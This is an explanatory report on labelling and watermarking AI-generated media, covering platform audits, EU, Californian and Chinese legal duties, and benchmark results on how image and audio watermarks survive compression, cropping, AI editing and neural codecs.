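A platform can use a mark that survives only if it has access to the mark's detector. OpenAI kept its Sora detector internal in 2025. By September 2026 it offered a free verification tool for images, but that tool checks single files rather than screening every upload to a social network.

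Platforms also decide how prominent to make a label. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. Auditors who count these will report higher labeling rates than auditors who count only what people see while scrolling.

### Ordinary posts

Audits that upload fresh files measure how platforms handle content from known generators. Pictures in an ordinary feed may already have been through several apps, or may come from tools that don't mark their output. *Drowning in AI Slop* collected 10,722 public posts in August 2026 by searching for terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", plus some AI-related words. Three annotators examined a sample of 500. Of the deepfakes they identified in contexts that EU law treats as posing systemic risks, only 33 per cent carried a platform label. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

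The 33 per cent figure can't be compared directly with the 61 per cent from the uploads, because nobody knows how many of the unlabelled deepfakes ever carried a signal. A missing label could mean that the signal was stripped, that the generator never added one, or that the platform missed it. The annotators also judged by eye, with moderate to substantial agreement. They classed something as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs, so the count may leave out the most convincing fakes.

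The same study cites earlier work by the research group AI Forensics on TikTok accounts that publish AI content automatically. In August 2025 the creators had labelled 30 per cent of the posts, and TikTok had labelled 1 per cent. A high share of labelled posts can reflect disclosure by creators more than surviving signals, so an audit needs to count creator and platform labels separately.

### Private messages

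All these field tests used posts on social networks, so their results don't carry over to WhatsApp, Signal or Telegram. Labelling is also harder on WhatsApp and Signal because they encrypt messages on the sender's phone, so the company's servers cannot see the picture. Only the sender's or the recipient's app could read a manifest and display a label. If the sender's app compresses the picture first and drops the metadata, the recipient's app can check only for a watermark. Sending the picture as a document usually avoids compression and would keep the manifest, but most people have no reason to do that.

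### Who has to mark, and who has to preserve

A generator can be legally obliged to add a signal that the next platform is free to delete. The main rules differ in how they divide the work between the two:

| Law | Duties on generators | Duties on platforms |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Mark output in machine-readable form | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | None | The largest platforms must reduce systemic risks; labelling is one listed measure |
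| California AI Transparency Act | Embed a hidden disclosure and offer a free verification tool | From January 2027: detect, disclose and not knowingly strip provenance data |
| China's labelling measures | Add visible labels and metadata | Check metadata, label posts and add their own metadata |

**The European Union.** Article 50(2) has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The deadline for older systems is 2 December, which Kazempourradi and colleagues trace to an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Every field test described here predates that deadline, so the missing marks in the September audit may have been lawful at the time. It is too early to say whether the duty has changed what generators do.

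*Provenance, Not Proof*, published by the United Nations University, points out that the Act's test of technical feasibility takes into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A provider whose mark disappears in a screenshot has therefore not automatically broken the law. But relying on metadata that routine uploads delete becomes harder to defend if better methods are available at reasonable cost.

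The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June to help companies comply. One part covers the provenance marks that providers of generators add, and the other covers the visible labels that users of those systems must show their audience. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the Code to become an important reference point for showing compliance with Article 50. UNU notes that the Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, because text that short carries too weak a signal.

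Anthropic, which has signed the Code, puts a watermark in text from supported Claude models and attaches C2PA credentials to supported files. It acknowledges in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that neither mark always lasts. The Code's signatories can thus meet their marking duty with signals they know ordinary handling may remove.

Article 50(4) separately requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it visibly, but exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. That exemption covers much of what people post on social media, so disclosure there depends largely on the platforms.

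The Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures that platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU can take against systemic risks, but it does not require them. The Commission's guidelines on elections go further and recommend that labels stay on content when other users share it on the same platform, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026). A platform can meet that recommendation by keeping the label in a database, but the label then does not travel with the file when someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere.

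California regulates both the systems that generate AI content and the platforms that distribute it. SB 1000, in force since 30 September 2026, extended the duties on generators to every publicly accessible system in the state, where the earlier law had covered only those with more than a million monthly users. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible, and must comply with or work alongside widely recognised industry standards. Ordinary metadata alone can hardly meet the permanence requirement, since a screenshot removes it. A proprietary watermark may last longer but is less likely to meet the industry-standards requirement. A generator that combines a C2PA manifest with a watermark has a better chance of meeting both.

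The platform duties begin on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final wording, signed on the same day as SB 1000. Large platforms must detect provenance data, tell users clearly whether it identifies content as AI-generated, and let them inspect it. To the extent technically feasible, they must not "knowingly strip" the data. The 2025 version of the rule, in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, covered content uploaded to or distributed on a platform. The new wording also covers content downloaded from a platform, where the September audit found most of the losses.

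The word "knowingly" may protect platforms less than it seems to, because a platform that must check every upload for provenance data will find it hard to argue that it didn't know the data was there. The exception for technical feasibility is a stronger defense, though services that re-sign resized images show that preservation is possible. AB 2713 does not explicitly require preserved data to still validate, so a platform might copy an old manifest into a compressed file, and users would then see a mismatch warning. Platforms need not keep personal information, which removes a common reason for deleting all provenance data.

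The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the measures signed that day. But AB 2713 itself refers to provenance data and digital signatures. It places no requirements on platforms for formats that don't comply or work with widely adopted standards, so a platform could argue that a proprietary watermark falls outside the rule.

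It is also unclear whether AB 853 covers private messaging. Its definition of large online platforms includes mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users, but refers to public-facing services, so one-to-one chats may not qualify. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* puts the civil penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day of non-compliance counting as a separate violation.

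China's measures on labelling synthetic content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, also bind generators and platforms. Generators must put a visible label on content that could mislead the public and an implicit one in the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files. If it marks the content as AI-generated, the platform labels the post as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares AI use, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If both are missing but the platform finds other traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected AI output.

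The Chinese rules thus account for metadata being lost in transmission, and they require platforms to write information about the content and the platform back into the file. A later service can then detect that an earlier one identified the content, unless someone strips the metadata again in between.

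## Image watermarks under compression, resizing, cropping and AI editing

An invisible watermark stays in a picture's pixels when a service deletes the metadata, but changes to the pixels can still damage it. The best current watermarks withstand compression and resizing well in laboratory tests. Cropping defeats several of them, and AI editing can erase a watermark without visibly changing the picture.

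### Training a watermark

Older watermarks followed hand-written rules, such as raising certain coefficients to store a one and lowering them to store a zero. Most recent ones come from two neural networks trained together. In each round of training, the encoder hides a random string of bits in an ordinary picture by adding a faint pattern. Software then damages the marked picture, for example by compressing or cropping it, and the decoder estimates the bits from the damaged copy. The training program then adjusts both networks slightly to reduce wrong bits and visible changes. After many rounds, the encoder produces patterns that the decoder can still read after this kind of damage. Kazempourradi and colleagues credit HiDDeN, a 2018 system, with showing that such joint training can make hidden data robust to noise.

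For SynthID's detector, Gowal and colleagues write the goal as follows:

minimise the average of L(g(t(f(x))), marked) + L(g(t(x)), unmarked), while d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f the encoder, t a randomly chosen distortion and g the decoder. L is the penalty for a wrong answer, d measures the visible difference between the original and the marked copy, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The second penalty trains the decoder on distorted pictures without a watermark, so that it doesn't mistake compression damage for one.

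JPEG compression is hard to include in training because its rounding hides small changes. Training relies on calculating how a tiny change in the pattern would change the penalty, but with a rounding step of 10, coefficients of 22 and 22.1 both become 20. Developers therefore often use a smooth approximation of JPEG, which may not match real compression. To address this, a system called MBRS used both real and simulated compression during training.

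A watermark's robustness depends heavily on which distortions the developer included in training. *ONRW* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set of cropping, rotation, resizing, brightness changes and JPEG compression, plus undamaged copies. If a developer never crops the training pictures, the networks can tie each bit to a fixed place in the frame, so the watermark works in training but fails when a user crops the picture.

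A watermark may survive a distortion that was absent from its training, but developers can't count on it. Gowal and colleagues note that researchers don't understand well how robustness to one distortion carries over to another. They also found that, in earlier tests, the developers of two watermarks left out some distortions: rotations and flips for Gaussian Shading, and several kinds of noise for Stable Signature.

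### The cost of a fainter mark or a longer payload

In an October 2026 benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues found that watermark survival depends sharply on strength. They work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software. They report that the company developed none of the watermarks they tested, and they have published their scripts and results.

They multiplied PixelSeal's pattern by several strength factors and compressed the marked pictures at JPEG quality 75. Fainter marks have a higher PSNR, a standard measure of image difference in decibels, and a rise of 6 decibels halves the typical change. The third column converts the average PSNR into grey levels on the usual 0–255 scale.

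| PixelSeal strength | PSNR | Typical change, in grey levels | Bits read correctly | Images with all 256 bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.6 dB | 0.7 | 90.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.125 | 49.8 dB | 0.8 | 96.5% | 10.6% |
| 0.15 | 48.3 dB | 1.0 | 98.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 (default) | 45.9 dB | 1.3 | 99.8% | 76.5% |
| 0.4 | 40.1 dB | 2.5 | 99.9% | 87.1% |

Increasing the watermark's strength by half, from 0.1 to 0.15, reduces the share of wrong bits from 9.3 to 1.2 per cent. Doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 makes only another tenth of the images fully readable.

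The watermark strength needed depends on whether the checker is testing for an expected payload or reading an unknown identifier. At a strength of 0.15, every image passed the expected-payload test, and at 0.1, 98.8 per cent did. Reading an unknown identifier requires a stronger watermark or error correction.

A longer payload also makes a watermark harder to read. One of the benchmark's smaller pictures, at 768 by 512 pixels, has 1,536 pixels for each of PixelSeal's 256 bits. ChunkySeal carries 1,024 bits, which leaves 384 pixels per bit and gives the decoder less evidence to average. After JPEG 75 it read 93.4 per cent of bits overall but 78.9 per cent in the set of small pictures, although its pattern was stronger than PixelSeal's at 0.15. Payloads that work in full-size photographs may therefore fail in thumbnails and other small pictures, which are common on the web.

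A stronger watermark may still not survive if it is in the wrong place. DWT-DCT, an older hand-designed watermark, changed the images more than most of the learned watermarks, with a PSNR of 39.3 decibels. After JPEG compression at quality 75, its decoder read only 51.8 per cent of the bits correctly, barely better than guessing. With DWT-DCT-SVD, a related hand-designed method, 97.4 per cent were read correctly.

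### Compression and cropping in the open benchmark

Kazempourradi and colleagues applied 14 transformations to 85 public images, most of them ordinary photographs. They compressed the images as JPEGs at qualities from 90 down to 50 and as WebP files at two qualities. They also shrank them to three-quarters and half size, blurred them, changed their brightness, and took centre crops of three sizes.

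Of the 25 combinations of watermark and strength tested, 18 met the requirements. One requirement was to keep at least 95 per cent of the watermark's bits after JPEG compression at quality 75, both overall and in the worst set of images. All 18 also survived the other compression settings, shrinking, blur and brightness changes. An upload that only shrinks and compresses a picture at these settings should therefore leave a good watermark readable.

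Cropping gave much more varied results. The hardest crop kept half of each side, and so a quarter of the area:

| Watermark | Payload bits | Bits read correctly after the crop | Average matching bits | Matches needed to confirm a known payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal | 256 | 50.3% | 129 | 167 |
| TrustMark-Q, strength 1.2 | 100 | 51.0% | 51 | 74 |
| PixelSeal, strength 0.15 | 256 | 82.6% | 211 | 167 |
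| WAM | 32 | 96.4% | 31 | 30 |

TrustMark and Video Seal were at chance. Misalignment is probably a larger cause than the loss of three-quarters of the picture, because WAM's bits could still be read from the same area. Suppose a decoder shrinks every picture to a width of 256 pixels before reading it. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, a detail 400 pixels from the left edge ends up 102 pixels from the edge. If a user first crops the picture to its middle 500 pixels, the same detail ends up 77 pixels from the edge and twice as large. A decoder built to read the pattern at its original size and position would then be reading the wrong part of the picture.

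WAM (Watermark Anything Model) avoids much of this problem because its decoder makes a prediction for each pixel, so it can estimate which parts of the picture are watermarked and read a message from a small area. The message is only 32 bits, which also helps because each bit can be spread over more pixels.

PixelSeal did much better than Video Seal in the benchmark, even though both have the same payload length. PixelSeal's different training method is a plausible cause, but the published comparison can't separate it from other differences between the networks.

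When a checker wants to confirm a known payload, PixelSeal has a larger margin for error than WAM, although WAM is clearly better on bit accuracy. PixelSeal matched 211 bits on average and needs only 167 to pass, while WAM fails if more than two bits are wrong. After JPEG compression at quality 75, WAM at its default strength read 99.4 per cent of bits correctly, more than PixelSeal did at strength 0.15, but 2.4 per cent of WAM's images failed the test and none of PixelSeal's did.

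TrustMark's error correction let it read unknown identifiers very reliably until the crops became too heavy. At default strength, TrustMark-Q returned the exact data from every image after JPEG 75 and from 85.2 per cent of images averaged over all 14 transformations. That is almost exactly what it would score if it recovered everything in 12 tests and nothing in the two heavier crops. Even after a crop that kept 70 per cent of each side, TrustMark recovered only 59.8 per cent of bits correctly.

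Other designs have different weak points. *AngelFingerprint* (2026) describes a watermark for AI image editors that stores its signal in medium-sized patterns, between coarse shapes and the finest texture. The watermark survived JPEG compression and cropping, but resizing could damage it by recalculating those patterns. A developer who reports only that a watermark is "robust" leaves out the most useful information, which is what transformations it survived and how strong they were.

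All three crops in the benchmark were centred and kept the image's aspect ratio, but people often crop differently. For example, cropping a 3:2 landscape photograph to a square keeps the full height but only two-thirds of the width, which could disturb a decoder in other ways.

### SynthID under 30 transformations

SynthID doesn't depend on which generator made a picture, so one decoder can serve many generators. Gowal and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. With SynthID's design, Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it can't strengthen the marks in pictures already in circulation.

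The published results come from Google's own test of SynthID-O, the version of its technology offered to partners. The team took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a widely used image collection, at 512 by 512 pixels and applied 30 transformations in six groups: colour, noise, overlays such as text and logos, quality, spatial changes such as rotation, and combinations. They ran each transformation once at a random strength and once at its most severe setting.

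For each watermark, the team set one threshold that would falsely flag an average of 0.1 per cent of unmarked images across all the transformations at their most severe. The table shows the share of marked images that each system detected at its threshold. Figures for the rival systems are rounded.

| System | All, random strength | All, most severe | Quality, random strength | Spatial, random strength | Combinations, most severe |
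|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 98.06% |
| WAM | 91% | 83% | 100% | 84% | 56% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 89% | 77% | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| TrustMark-Q | 79% | 69% | 100% | 41% | 21% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 100% | 25% | 27% |

These systems score almost the same in the quality group, but WAM does better than Video Seal and TrustMark in the spatial group. Kazempourradi and colleagues found a similar weakness using different images and their own code, which makes Google's figures for those rivals more credible.

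SynthID-O's lead is harder to judge. Google chose the transformations, and its researchers had made listing and tuning such transformations a central part of SynthID's development. They tested the rivals as published, without retraining them for the same transformations, so part of SynthID-O's lead may reflect better preparation for this test. The open benchmark can't show whether it does, because it covered only openly available models and so excluded SynthID-O.

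Google's testing method also gave some rivals an advantage. Most of them have no separate detection score, so Google assumed that the checker already knew their payload. SynthID-O didn't need that assumption, because Google trained it to detect the watermark and read the payload as separate tasks. When Google used payload matching for SynthID-O too, its detection rate at the most severe settings fell only to about 98.9 per cent.

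Detection survives more distortion than the payload does. Under the most severe combinations of transformations, SynthID-O detected 98.06 per cent of marked images but read only 89.46 per cent of the payload bits correctly. In a 136-bit payload, that is about 14 wrong bits per image before any error correction. A checker could then learn that an image has a SynthID mark but be unable to read its identifier.

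SynthID-O combined this robustness with the fewest added flaws when human raters inspected 1,000 generated images with and without each watermark. StegaStamp, which matched or beat SynthID-O in robustness to noise and quality changes, added the most flaws. TrustMark-Q did well on computed measures such as PSNR but poorly with the raters, so PSNR is only a rough guide to what people notice.

Google measured its watermark's visibility on generated images but tested its robustness on photographs, and the open benchmark also used photographs. Robustness may differ for generated logos, flat drawings and pixel art. Gowal and colleagues say that such pictures are hard to watermark invisibly, that their watermarks are sometimes fragile, and that a developer can choose not to mark nearly uniform images.

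### When software redraws the picture

Many AI editors partly destroy a picture and have a model rebuild it, so even brightening a photograph or removing a blemish may produce entirely new pixels. A conventional brightness slider applies a fixed rule to the existing pixels.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, analyse editors based on diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step. Such an editor first mixes the original with random noise:

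noisy picture = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for heavier edits. The model then removes the noise while following the user's instruction.

A rough calculation shows why this damages a watermark so badly. If a is 0.5, the picture and the noise have the same weight. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 corresponds to about 128 grey levels, while PixelSeal's pattern at strength 0.15 averages about one. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, or 3,072 for each of the watermark's 256 bits. Averaging over 3,072 values reduces the noise about 55-fold, but it is still more than twice as strong as the mark. Even an ideal decoder would get only about two bits in three right. Many AI editors add the noise to a compact internal version of the picture instead, so these figures illustrate the scale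 of the problem but don't predict the result for a given app.

Rebuilding a noised image with an AI model usually weakens the watermark further. The model fills in detail typical of natural pictures, which doesn't include a faint artificial pattern. It also can't restore payload information that the noise has destroyed, since it never had the payload. The rebuilt picture can show the same face in the same place but have new texture everywhere. JPEG compression, by contrast, keeps the coarse patterns of the original, with rounding errors that a watermark decoder can average out.

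A light edit adds less noise and preserves more of the watermark. If an app changes only a selected area and copies the other pixels back unchanged, the watermark may still be readable outside that area, especially by a decoder like WAM's. If the app passes the whole image through its model, pixels may change even in parts that look untouched.

AI upscaling raises the same problem. Conventional enlargement calculates new pixels from their neighbours and largely preserves coarse patterns, whereas an AI upscaler generates plausible new detail. If the upscaler stays close to the small picture's coarse light and dark areas, a mark stored there may survive, but if it redraws them with a diffusion model, the mark is at the same risk as in an AI edit. The benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues tested conventional shrinking but no AI upscaler, so its good results for resizing don't apply to AI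 upscaling.

*One Prompt Is Enough* (2026) tested six public image models and three watermarks across 1,800 reconstructed images. It found that reconstruction could preserve a picture's content while making its watermark unreliable. This supports the concern that AI editing can damage watermarks, although the study was about watermark removal.

Qi and colleagues give a useful account of the mechanism but report no measurements. They call the figures in their tables "hypothetical but realistic", so those figures can't show how often real edits erase a watermark.

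Some watermarks survive when an AI model rebuilds the picture. *SpecGuard* (2025) reports that its watermark remained detectable after a diffusion model had added and removed noise twice. Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID robust to weak forms of rebuilding, such as passing a picture through an autoencoder, but their main results cover only a set of 30 basic transformations. Ding and colleagues put the watermark into the noise from which a diffusion model rebuilds the picture, and report that it strongly resists both compression by neural autoencoders and diffusion-based attacks.

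The developers making these claims tested their own methods, each using different images and settings. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard set of tests for visibility, readability and resistance to attack, which should make such claims easier to compare.

An AI editor may also add its own watermark. Google says it marks all the images its AI systems generate, and AngelFingerprint is meant for editing models. If the editor erases one company's mark and adds another's, a check will show that AI software processed the image but may not show which generator made the original.

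### Live uploads, screenshots and photographs of screens

The bit-accuracy and detection figures for PixelSeal, TrustMark and SynthID-O come from simulated processing. A few tests have used live services. The SynthID marks that remained after the September 2026 uploads in *Drowning in AI Slop* are direct evidence that a deployed watermark can survive being uploaded to a social network, but the test covered only a small set of files on one day.

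*Stego Battlefield* (2026) tested ten pictures containing hidden data on each platform. X and Instagram added no compression, and the researchers could reliably extract the data from the downloaded pictures. Facebook resamples and compresses uploads. The hidden data were not provenance marks, but a watermark designed to withstand compression should survive more easily on a platform that adds none. Ten pictures per platform are too few to establish whether X and Instagram treat larger files or other formats the same way.

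SpecGuard also tested its watermark on images shared through social networks, including Facebook, and on images edited with Photoshop's AI filters. Readings were expected to worsen as the edits became heavier.

The term "simulated screenshot" covers very different tests. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) simulates one by shrinking a picture to 75 per cent, compressing it at JPEG quality 70 and enlarging it to its original size. The full picture stays in its original position, without the menus and captions of a real screenshot, so this mainly tests compression and resizing.

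In a separate experiment on product photographs, Kazempourradi and colleagues used a different simulation, in the style of AugLy, a software library that pastes pictures into a mock social media page. TrustMark-Q did not survive this, and it also failed after adding a border or rotating the picture by 5 degrees, because these changes moved the pattern out of alignment with the decoder. Cropping a real screenshot exactly to the picture's edges might restore the alignment, but most people who forward screenshots don't do that.

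*Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026) describes a watermark designed to be read from photos of screens. Its PSNR of 35.85 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about four grey levels, compared with one for PixelSeal at strength 0.15. The two figures come from different pictures, but they suggest how much stronger a watermark may have to be to survive being photographed.

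StegaStamp was designed for pictures that are printed and rephotographed. It did poorly in Google's spatial tests, so a mark designed for that use won't necessarily survive every rotation, flip or crop. Google's comparison and the open benchmark both used digital copies, so neither measured how well StegaStamp or any other mark survives printing.

The experiment on product photographs simulated the effects of photographing a displayed or printed image by combining a change of perspective, defocus, sensor noise, altered tones and JPEG compression at quality 80. TrustMark-Q survived this better than the fingerprint in the same comparison. The simulation leaves out the ripple patterns that appear when a camera photographs a screen's pixel grid, and the ink dots of a printed page, both of which add fine detail on top of the watermark.

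## Audio and video watermarks under codecs, phone lines and re-recording

Most recent audio and video watermarks, like those for still images, use paired neural networks, one that learns to add a faint pattern and one that learns to read it. Whether an audio watermark survives depends largely on which frequencies hold it, because phone lines, loudspeakers and codecs remove different parts of the sound. A video watermark usually appears in every frame, so the decoder has many chances to read it. But video codecs build most frames from pieces of other frames, which can erase a faint pattern.

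### Two AudioSeal models on a narrow line

AudioSeal is an open audio watermark with a 16-bit payload, available as a base model and a streaming model. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested both in the audio part of their October 2026 benchmark, using 40 clips of speech and six of music, each at three sample rates. They applied ten kinds of processing, such as MP3 compression, slight noise and a change in volume. One test reduced the sound to 8,000 samples a second, the rate of a traditional phone line, and then restored the original rate. Afterwards, the base model's decoder read 99.9 per cent of the bits correctly, while the streaming model's read 50.5 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

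Audio sampled 8,000 times per second can't carry tones above 4,000 hertz, so resampling software filters them out before lowering the rate to keep them from reappearing as false low tones. Restoring the original rate adds samples but can't bring back the missing tones.

The team subtracted the original sound from the marked sound to find which frequencies held each watermark's energy. The base model's watermark was mostly below about 2,000 hertz, well inside the phone band. The streaming model's watermark was mostly between 4,000 and 6,000 hertz, where the filter removed it.

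Making the streaming watermark louder doesn't solve this. Averaged over the ten tests, the decoder recovered the exact payload from 84.2 per cent of files at strength 0.5 and 89.4 per cent at strength 1. A watermark that survived nine tests perfectly and failed the tenth completely would average 90 per cent.

Many newer phone and internet calls use 16,000 samples a second and can carry tones up to nearly 8,000 hertz. The streaming model's frequencies would fit within that range. A call can fall back to the narrower format if one of the networks doesn't support the wider one, so the same voice message could keep its watermark on one call and lose it on the next. Someone who later checks a recording may not know which format the call used.

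Losing low frequencies can also damage a watermark. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) filtered 2,000 three-second speech clips in two ways. When they removed almost everything above 750 hertz, AudioSeal's detector still found the watermark in 99.5 per cent of clips, but recovered the full message from only 3 per cent. When they removed the sound below 1,500 hertz, detection fell to 76.1 per cent and full recovery to 0.5 per cent. A small loudspeaker that reproduces little bass filters sound in a similar way to the second test, but less severely.

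WavMark, another open watermark, spreads its pattern across the whole band in one-second blocks. Every message survived the 1,500-hertz filter intact. In the October benchmark, WavMark returned the exact payload from an average of 99.3 per cent of files across all ten tests, so it must have survived the 8,000-sample round trip too. However, it reduces sound quality more than AudioSeal's base model does. For speech, it scored 4.15 on PESQ, a quality scale that ends a little above 4.6, while AudioSeal's base model scored 4.44.

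### What MP3 and AAC remove

MP3 and AAC encoders cut sound into short overlapping pieces, describe each piece as a mixture of frequencies, and round the strength of each frequency, much as JPEG does with patterns in a picture. They also estimate what a listener can't hear, so they can describe those sounds very coarsely or leave them out. For example, a loud tone at 1,000 hertz hides a much quieter one at 1,100 hertz.

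*Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) attributes the weakness of older, hand-designed audio watermarks to codec compression, because codecs discard sound using much the same models of hearing that the watermarks use to stay inaudible.

Learned watermarks largely survive MP3 compression. In the October benchmark, AudioSeal's base model kept 99.7 per cent of its bits at 128 kilobits a second, a common setting, and WavMark kept all of them. AudioSeal's exact payload survived in 97.8 per cent of files. Compressing much more heavily, to 32 kilobits a second, does little more damage. Brulec and colleagues recovered every AudioSeal message and 86.9 per cent of WavMark's at that rate.

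Perth, an open design that signals only that a watermark is present, does less well. After MP3 compression, its detector found the watermark in 83.3 per cent of the files in the weakest group. It also reported a watermark in two of the 46 clips when they carried none.

MP3 and AAC encoders can shift a recording slightly in time, which could cause errors in a decoder that expects each bit at a fixed moment. Kazempourradi and colleagues first corrected for the shift by aligning each compressed copy with the original. A real checker has only the copy, so they repeated the MP3 and AAC tests without the correction. AudioSeal's base model then kept 99.9 per cent of its bits, compared with 99.7 per cent after alignment, and WavMark again kept all of its bits. The shift did no harm because AudioSeal reads the sound frame by frame and WavMark searches for a known synchronisation pattern.

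These figures come from fairly gentle processing. In a separate experiment, the same team applied 20 changes, many of them harsher, to recordings from a collection of mostly music. The changes included Opus compression at 24 kilobits a second, loud background music, reverberation, short excerpts and altered pitch. AudioSeal returned its exact payload from only 24 per cent of the copies. The two results don't conflict, but anyone who quotes the 99.7 per cent figure should say that it comes from codecs and mild processing.

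AudioSeal's false-positive rate stayed low in the harsher experiment, where its detector flagged one of 8,400 altered copies of unmarked tracks. The copies came from 400 tracks, so they are not 8,400 independent tests, but they still give stronger evidence than the 46 unmarked clips in the main benchmark.

### Why neural codecs are different

MP3 approximates the original waveform, and a watermark decoder can average away many of the small errors. A neural codec instead produces a new waveform that should sound the same. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) describes this process as analysis, quantisation and synthesis, and identifies it as a severe problem for watermarks added to finished audio.

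In one version of the neural codec DAC, for example, an encoder network turns each second of sound into 75 short descriptions. The codec replaces each description with one entry from each of up to 32 learned lists of 1,024 typical patterns. The first list supplies a rough match, and each later list supplies the closest correction to the remaining error. Choosing one entry out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so using all 32 lists takes 75 × 32 × 10 = 24,000 bits a second. A decoder network then generates sound from the chosen entries.

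At a lower bit rate, the codec uses fewer lists and drops the finest corrections, which are a likely place for an inaudible pattern. The lists are also learned from ordinary sound, so they may contain no entry that resembles the watermark.

*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) measured the effect on 1,000 speech recordings. The table gives the share of marked recordings that each detector found at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, so a score near 1 per cent means that the detector can no longer find the watermark. The last column shows one of the study's own watermarks, which was trained with the neural codecs Mimi and SNAC.

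| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | Trained with Mimi and SNAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 32 kb/s | 100% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Opus, 32 kb/s | 100% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Nothing above 4,000 Hz | 100% | 100% | 69.4% |
| Background noise | 99.9% | 98.3% | 88.5% |
| Simulated room echo | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| DAC, 8 kb/s | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| EnCodec, 12 kb/s | 99.2% | 2.5% | 97.9% |
| EnCodec, 6 kb/s | 62.7% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
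| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kb/s | 2.2% | 2.2% | 62.6% |
| NanoCodec, 1.9 kb/s | 0.9% | 0.4% | 77.2% |
| Mimi, 1.1 kb/s | 1.3% | 0.2% | 83.6% |
| SNAC, 1 kb/s | 1.0% | 1.1% | 80.0% |

Only some of the gap between MP3 and the neural codecs comes from the bit rate. Mimi uses about a thirtieth as many bits as even this very compressed MP3, but Brulec and colleagues also found a gap between MP3 at 32 kilobits a second and EnCodec at 24. Every AudioSeal message was intact after MP3, compared with only 65 per cent after EnCodec. WavMark's detector found 96.7 per cent of its watermarks after MP3 and none after EnCodec.

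The losses also add up when a recording goes through EnCodec several times:

| Passes through EnCodec at 24 kb/s | AudioSeal detected | AudioSeal message intact | DeltaMark detected | DeltaMark message intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 65.0% | 99.9% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 20.4% | 98.5% | 60.6% |
| 3 | 39.3% | 4.0% | 94.9% | 40.4% |
| 4 | 11.2% | 0.6% | 89.3% | 24.6% |

Brulec and colleagues' watermark, DeltaMark, adds its pattern to EnCodec's internal description of the sound, and EnCodec's decoder turns the result into audio. In effect, this puts the watermark in features that the codec is designed to keep. After passing through EnCodec at 24 kilobits a second, 46 per cent of the learned pattern survived in its original direction, compared with 24 per cent of a random pattern of equal strength.

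That robustness comes with lower sound quality. DeltaMark scored 3.32 on PESQ, compared with 4.48 for AudioSeal. Passing the sound through EnCodec's encoder and decoder without a watermark lowered the score to 3.89, so a good part of the loss comes from the codec that carries the mark.

Training against one neural codec doesn't protect a watermark from the others. Juvela's version trained only with EnCodec was detectable in 99.7 per cent of recordings after EnCodec, but in 1.1 per cent after Mimi and 21 per cent of recordings that had not gone through any codec. Training with both Mimi and SNAC gave much broader protection, but that watermark did worse than AudioSeal under MP3, room echo and the phone-band filter. Similarly, DeltaMark's detector found 6.9 per cent of its watermarks after TiCodec, which was not used in its training.

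The two studies found similar detection rates for AudioSeal after EnCodec at 6 kilobits a second, 62.7 and 60.5 per cent. But after DAC, Juvela detected WavMark in 99.4 per cent of recordings, and Brulec and colleagues detected it in none. The studies used different versions of DAC and read WavMark differently. Juvela assumed that the checker knew where each one-second block began, averaged the bits over all the blocks, and counted how many matched a known code. Brulec and colleagues required an exact match of a 16-bit synchronisation pattern, so one wrong bit in it caused a miss. Finding the watermark in an unfamiliar file is closer to the stricter test.

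Positive results from AudioSeal's detector are also less reliable at very low bit rates. After EnCodec compression at 1.5 kilobits a second, the detector flagged 26.9 per cent of marked clips and 7.6 per cent of unmarked ones.

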